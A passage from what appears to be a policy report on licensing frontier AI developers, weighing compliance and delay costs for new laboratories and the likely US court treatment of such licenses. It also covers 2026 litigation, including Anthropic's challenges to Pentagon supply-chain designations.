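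Critics on the right stress fixed costs. The newsletter amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers with a better training run cannot wait for one. It cites a 2025 Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine, which treats auditing procedures as natural places for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The newsletter also argues that an order to stop development could put a small laboratory out of business, because investors and engineers would leave before the case ended.

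The two budgets support only part of this argument. Direct costs take a larger share of the newcomer's budget than of the laboratory's. They would not keep the newcomer out of the market, but a shortage of assessors could.

Suppose three assessment teams each need 60 days for a review. If six applications from established companies arrive just before the newcomer's, the newcomer waits 120 days for a free team and another 60 for its own review. It spends about $490 million over those 180 days. With six teams, it would get a decision after 120 days and spend $164 million less. Three more teams of 20 people would cost $24 million a year, so public money for testing could save newcomers far more than it cost.

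The FRONTIER Act leaves this mostly to the market. An IVO could hire specialists as subcontractors to help spread the work. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the IVO market, but the newsletter fairly objects that this report would identify a shortage only after it had begun.

### What older regimes did to newcomers

The clearest evidence that requiring approval can favor large companies comes from drugs. Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened approval in 1962. The fall had begun before the law and also happened in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules badly damaged research productivity at smaller companies.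 Productivity fell less at larger ones, which more than made up for it in sales because they had fewer competitors.

Even so, small companies now originate more than half of new American drugs, although many sell the drug or the whole company to a larger one before the final trials. AI licensing could similarly lead newcomers to build good models and then sell themselves to a laboratory that already has a compliance department. An AI developer, however, lacks the years of patent protection that a drug company has after approval, and could lose its lead while waiting for a license.

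Medical devices are a more useful comparison on procedure. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 34%, or about seven months, longer than those that followed. Small companies were less likely to be first. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device.

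*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles and add specific rules as they learn. This approach suits a young technology, but it depends on the paper's stated assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue probably can, but each month spent finding out what "safe" means costs the newcomer more than $80 million. Regulators could keep the principles and also publish worked examples of safety cases that passed and failed.

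Applying for regulatory approval can be expensive and slow, as it has been in nuclear power. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, says it spent about $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing to apply for certification of its first design. It applied at the end of 2016 and received the certification in January 2023. Much of that money paid for engineering that any safe reactor would have needed, so the figure overstates the cost of regulation. But if a new AI developer had to wait six years for a license, its model would be obsolete by the time it was approved.

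### Ways to protect newcomers, and who asks for the rules

High thresholds are the most common reply to the charge that licensing protects incumbents. *Certified Safe* also uses a high threshold, but still lists regulatory overhead among its main challenges. Thresholds protect ordinary start-ups well but do little for the newcomer in this example, which is trying to build the kind of model that a license is meant to cover.

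Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, spending on security and evaluation counts toward the $1 billion AI spending threshold for large developers. A company with enough revenue and $980 million of other AI spending could therefore become a large developer by spending $20 million on security and evaluation. Congress could easily exclude such spending from the test.

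Fees based on revenue would save the newcomer up to $10 million a year. This is worth doing, but faster reviews would help more. The regulator could reserve some assessment teams for first-time applicants or start reviewing their models during training. It could also let a newcomer reuse test results from government laboratories.

Supporters of regulation add that the total cost of compliance is small compared with the industry's budgets. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* calls the cost trivial for trillion-dollar companies and criticizes opponents for not trying to estimate it. The claim is right about a laboratory's direct costs, but it leaves out the cost of delay, which neither side has estimated properly.

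Developers that publish their weights would need a stronger safety case than companies that keep their models on their own servers, yet they earn little directly from a file that anyone can copy. Some would decide not to publish, and the universities and small companies that use open models would lose access to them without having had a say.

Developers of much smaller open models could not afford even modest compliance costs. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, a leading open model in 2023, would cost less than $1 million. The Future Society's lowest estimate of compliance costs, for a model trained with 10^24 operations, is about €824,000, which would nearly double the cost of Falcon. A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts such models, so open-weight developers have good reason to watch any proposal to lower it.

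Incumbents' lobbying for regulation makes people suspicious. Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, and OpenAI lobbyists supported provisions of the FRONTIER Act in 2026. According to amuse on X, Vice President Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for the rules. A few days earlier, Chris Lehane of OpenAI had written that a serious framework "should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power".

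A company might ask for regulation because it fears its own technology, because it wants to burden competitors, or both. No one can tell which from its public statements, but its position on details is better evidence. A company that sincerely wanted safety, not protection from competitors, should accept revenue-based fees, public funding for assessors, and government help for new applicants. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are some evidence against simple regulatory capture, since the most expensive duty falls only on the largest developers. A license that covered every frontier model would lose that advantage unless Congress added other help for small applicants.

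### The $600 billion estimate

Industry groups have published much larger figures, but these mostly measure things other than compliance costs. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. The estimate, by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, consists of $561 billion from higher tax receipts and $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts.

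Wagener bases his estimate of tax receipts on a forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and he attributes the whole increase to preemption. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws stayed in force. If those laws held back a tenth of the gain, the estimate would fall to $56 billion.

The forecast comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, which estimates the effect of AI itself. In a very preliminary analysis, the same group estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the decade, which is less than the tax revenue Wagener attributes to removing state laws.

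To estimate the contract savings, Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use among contractors by 20%, which gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of spending. He cites a CCIA survey for the 15% but no evidence for the 20%. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the total benefit of a similar policy at up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled mainly because in the later version AI's yearly boost to GDP grows to $659 billion by 2035, while in the earlier one it stays at $120 billion.

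Even if this estimate were sound, it would be of little use in assessing licensing. It covers all state AI laws, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, and few of them deal with frontier models. Congress could also override every state law and create a federal license in the same bill. The country would then get whatever savings uniform rules bring and still pay for the license.

Other figures in this debate have the same weakness. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 if the effects of Colorado's AI law spread nationwide. That law concerned businesses that used AI for decisions such as hiring. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites an industry estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of AI systems. A 2021 study for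 the European Commission gives the same figure for high-risk systems at companies that had previously taken none of the required measures.

The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* has better evidence for linking Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, to fewer new apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps entering Google's store fell by about half after the law took effect. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, so this finding is weak evidence of how a rule for half a dozen developers would work. It is a good reason to avoid thresholds low enough to cover smaller companies.

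### Setting the costs against the harm

If six developers each paid $100 million a year, the direct cost would be $600 million. One 45-day suspension of the laboratory's model would bring that year's total to about $3.1 billion. This total overstates the cost to society because it counts all lost revenue. The table shows how much licensing would have to lower the yearly chance of a disaster to be worth these sums.

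| Loss from one disaster | Reduction needed at $600 million a year | Reduction needed at $3.1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 60 percentage points | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |
| $16 trillion | 0.004 points | 0.02 points |

The smallest loss is the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. Its threshold for casualties leads to a similar result, because federal agencies value a prevented death at about $13 million, which puts 50 deaths at roughly $650 million. A license that only prevented disasters of this size would cost more than it saved. The largest loss is David Cutler and Lawrence Summers's 2020 estimate of what COVID-19 would cost the United States, including the value of lives lost. A license would cover its direct costs if it prevented one disaster of that size in 25,000 years.

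People can justify or reject almost any license depending on how large a disaster they assume. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one, a problem Carpenter (2024) calls Knightian uncertainty. It is also unclear what share of disasters a license would prevent, since current tests miss some dangerous abilities and a license would not bind foreign laboratories with no American business.

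The uncertainty matters less for direct costs than it may seem. Someone who thinks there is a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, and that a license would prevent a third of such disasters, should be willing to pay about $330 million a year for licensing. That is roughly half the direct cost in this example, but developers already do many of the evaluations and buy much of the security, so the extra cost of a license could well be below $330 million. Delay is harder to justify on the same assumptions. One mistaken 45-day suspension, at $2.5 billion, would cancel out more than seven years of the expected benefit.

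## Whether US courts would uphold a license

No American court has ruled on a license for frontier AI, because no such license exists. A developer challenging one could argue that it restricts speech, that the agency lacks the power it claims, that inspectors need warrants, or that officials must hold a hearing before they stop a model. Courts have answered these questions for other industries, and in 2026 they began to answer some for AI companies. Courts would probably uphold a license for hosted services if Congress clearly enacted it, but the outcome would be much less certain for a license to publish weights.

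### Whether a model is speech

Under the export rules of the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein needed a government license to post online the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held by 2 to 1 that source code, the form of a program that people read and write, was expression. It struck down the license requirement because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no final deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. Later judges may therefore find the opinion persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

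Two other appeals courts agreed that code is speech, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Both added that code makes machines do things, and that the government has more freedom to regulate this function than the speech. In *Corley*, the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A researcher can read an algorithm to learn an idea, while weights are billions of numbers used mostly to control what a computer does. However, scientists do study published weights, and a developer could say it publishes them for the same reason Bernstein published his program. A cautious drafter should assume that a court will find some speech in the weights.

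Whether a model's answers count as protected speech is just as unsettled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, without giving the model rights of its own. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. xAI took the opposite view when it sued Colorado in April 2026. It argued that the state's law against algorithmic discrimination would force it to redesign or retrain its Grok model to express Colorado's idea of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). No judge ruled on that argument. xAI and the state had agreed on the order that halted enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026).

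The reason for refusing a model would probably matter more than these definitions. Refusing a model because it criticized the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional. If the office refused a model because it could break into computer networks, the government would say it was regulating conduct. Courts would then apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which requires an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this level of review in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It deferred heavily to Congress on national security and upheld a law that banned TikTok in the US unless its Chinese owner sold the American service.

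The developer has a better argument about biological weapons, because a test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on the content of its answers. Rules based on content usually face strict scrutiny, which few survive. The government would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court applied a demanding standard and still upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups. Under that precedent, a license would have a good chance if it were limited to help that is not otherwise publicly available, as in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but not if it also restricted misinformation.

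### Permission to sell, publish weights or publish research

A prior restraint makes someone get permission before speaking, and courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a theater owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the law does not protect it.
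- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief.
- The court must decide promptly.

In later cases about adult business licenses, the Court relaxed the first safeguard. When officials apply neutral criteria and do not judge particular expression, the burden of suing can fall on the applicant.

| What needs permission | Developer's speech claim | Likely treatment | Prospects of the license |
|---|---|---|---|
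| A hosted service | The license limits what users can create and how the developer designs its model | *O'Brien* test and the relaxed safeguards | Good |
| Publishing weights | The license stops publication itself, as in *Bernstein* | *O'Brien* test, probably with all three *Freedman* safeguards | Uncertain |
| Publishing research | The license suppresses ideas | Strong presumption against it | Poor, except for narrow and very dangerous details |

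Mark and Scher treat limits on open release and on access through an API as the same kind of administrative restraint, and expect courts to permit both. But a ban on open release stops a company from giving other researchers the weights they want to study, whereas a company that cannot sell a hosted service can still describe the model, publish papers about it and share its code.

This difference affects how long a regulator can take to decide on a license. Earlier sections favored a 60-day review in which silence does not count as approval. That should be acceptable for a hosted service if the developer can ask a court to force a decision, but for speech it is close to what the Court forbade in *Freedman*. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court found 50 to 57 days too long for Chicago's film censors to take before going to court. Judges would probably allow more time to test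 a model than to watch a film, though nobody knows how much more.

The legally safest rule for weights would let the developer publish unless the office sued by a fixed date and proved the danger. But a license is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, and this rule would shift that burden to the government. The government would then have the weakest form of control over the one kind of release that nobody can undo. Congress might reasonably accept the legal risk and keep the burden on the developer, but it should put the rule for weights in a separate section so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest of the law in force.

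Some proposals would let the government classify dangerous AI research, as it does with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher think this would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government failed to meet such a standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A licensing law can avoid this problem by not restricting research papers.

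### What the 2026 disclosure ruling allows

A license would also make companies disclose information. California's AB 2013 already requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. xAI sued, and in early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that it probably regulated only commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The same reasoning would help to defend a public register or a published safety framework, but a duty to give opinions on contested political questions would be harder to justify.

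The ruling was preliminary. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes that xAI lost its trade-secret argument because it argued in general terms and did not show what was distinctive about its data. A company with better evidence could try again. xAI also argued that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court mostly rejected that argument from a pesticide maker that had submitted data knowing the government might disclose it. But the Court said the company could have a claim over data it had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy. A licensing statute should therefore specify in advance what the office may publish, and any later change to that rule should not apply to old filings.

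Other 2026 rulings on technology and speech are less useful for predicting whether courts would uphold a license. In August, a federal judge in California declined to block limits on personalized social media feeds, as Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports. A feed mainly arranges other people's posts, so it is only loosely comparable to a chatbot. In September, a Minnesota judge refused to block a ban on AI tools that create nude images of people, but mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

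### Why the power has to come from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clause to move the country away from coal. The Court added a second obstacle in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) when it ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges then check only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

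An executive order cannot supply the missing authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and since then a president has needed a statute or a constitutional power to command private companies. The June 2 order disclaimed any licensing power, so if OpenAI had refused to limit GPT-5.6, the administration would have needed some other law to force it.

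Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it to govern transfers to foreigners. A developer would argue that applying it to decide which models Americans can use, as the June 12 order did in effect, raises a major question. *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) supports this argument, because the Supreme Court held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the justices who joined the main dissent thought it should not apply to foreign affairs.

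An export order is also hard for the developer to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still raise constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly exceeded their authority, but judges seldom accept the second argument. So a legally doubtful export order could stay in force for months. The June controls ended before any court had ruled on them.

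Courts would be much more likely to uphold a license if a statute clearly authorized it. The July House text of the FRONTIER Act is an example of such a delegation, although it licenses assessors, not developers. It names the responsible official, defines the covered models and the harm, and requires public notice and comment for every regulation. Its test of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk is broad, but the Supreme Court has upheld broader ones. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court also allowed a private body to help run a federal program because the agency kept the final decision. An IVO could likewise advise on a license, but an official should grant or refuse it.

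Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to approval regulation. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue the main regulations, which is very little time for a full round of public comment on a new technology. If the office rushed, a challenger could easily argue that it had ignored important objections. Congress could avoid part of the delay by writing the first standards into the statute, or by letting the office issue temporary rules immediately and take comments afterwards.

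States can license developers without permission from Congress unless federal law preempts them, but the Constitution's commerce clause limits what they can do. xAI complained that Colorado's law applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer had built it. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakens this objection, because the Supreme Court let California set conditions for pork sold there even though nearly all the farms were in other states. New York could probably require a license for a service offered to New Yorkers, but it would have much more trouble forbidding a company to train a model in Texas.

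### Inspecting without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. The warrant is easy to get, since the agency only has to show that it chose the site under a neutral plan.

The government can inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant if it meets the requirements of *New York v. Burger* (1987), which upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard. It must have a substantial interest and a need for warrantless inspections, and a statute must limit their time, place and scope. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.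 It held that when police demand guest records, hotels must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

A developer would rely on *Patel* and add that AI has almost no history of regulation. The government's best answer is a passage in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mine inspection case. The Court wrote that it would be absurd if new industries with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant merely because their regulation was recent. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well if the judge accepts that the risk is real. Still, *Patel* is more recent, and a drafter would be unwise to rely on the exception to the warrant requirement.

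A licensing law can work without warrantless searches. A license can require scheduled access to models and records, and the licensing office can issue subpoenas that the developer may challenge before complying. For surprise visits, an inspector can get a warrant without telling the company. An order to preserve logs during a dispute would prevent most of the harm from delay. The statute should also bar inspectors from reading customers' conversations unless they have a specific reason to, because users have privacy rights that the developer cannot waive for them. The same limits should apply to private assessors such as IVOs, since an assessor that searches on the government's orders may count as a government agent.

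### Stopping a model before the hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes property, and a license that a company already holds usually counts as property. An applicant has a weaker claim. Mark and Scher consider the due process problem negligible but advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They may underestimate the problem with emergency orders, which can cost a developer billions.

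Courts balance the company's interest, the risk of error and the government's need for speed. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed officials to shut dangerous mines at once and hold the hearing later. That hearing must come soon. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) upheld the immediate suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test, but found the New York law unconstitutional because it did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards.

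Courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act, which gives a developer a hearing while a provisional order is in force. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to challenge because its orders have no expiry date and its 48-hour window for reconsideration gives a developer little time to gather evidence. Developers can take an order to an appeals court, which would help the government defend the Act.

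If a regulator revoked a license based partly on secret evidence, the developer could demand to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to do both before the president made it sell its American wind farms.

### The two Anthropic cases

The most important AI lawsuits of 2026 concern what the Pentagon buys rather than licensing. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

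| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which requires an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | No notice or chance to respond | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards |
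| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already blocked the government's measures in March (Gold and Cole, *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic*, 2026). In her final ruling, she found for Anthropic on four of its five claims. A Pentagon memorandum had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, a mistake the company could have "readily dispelled" at a hearing. This is a good practical reason to hear the developer early, even when the Constitution allows officials to wait.

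In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's reason for the other designation. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. It read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to cover such training even without a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant to let the Pentagon make a contractor choose between agreeing to its demands and being labeled a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

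Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, its petition argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice rules and that the majority wrongly excused this by reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed his decision. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

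Even if the September ruling stands, it gives only limited support to a licensing office, because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what everyone else may buy. The two cases suggest that the outcome can depend on a few words in a statute, and that a court may overturn an otherwise defensible order if officials boast about punishing the company.

### What a drafter should include

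A statute with the following features would have the best chance in court:

- **Express authority.** Congress should write that the office may refuse, condition, suspend and revoke licenses for training, internal use and release, so that nobody has to infer the power from a general clause.
- **Criteria limited to catastrophic capabilities and security.** The law should forbid officials to consider a model's political views or the developer's public statements.
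- **Separate rules for weights.** They should have shorter deadlines and faster judicial review than those for hosted services, and a severability clause should keep the rest of the law in force if they fail. Research papers should need no license.
- **Written reasons on a public standard.** The developer should see all the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. A judge should be able to review the classified part.
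- **Warrants or subpoenas for contested inspections**, with a duty to preserve records in the meantime.
- **Emergency orders that expire**, with a hearing within days and a court able to review the facts soon afterwards.
- **Fines that the government seeks in court.** In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud without a jury trial. The Kill Switch Act, which lets Homeland Security set fines itself, invites a similar challenge.

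A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be a less reliable safeguard than it once was, because the Supreme Court has become less willing since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) to let Congress protect agency heads from dismissal by the president. Whatever form the agency takes, the statute should require political officials to publish their reasons when they overrule the technical staff, since that duty does not depend on anyone's job security.
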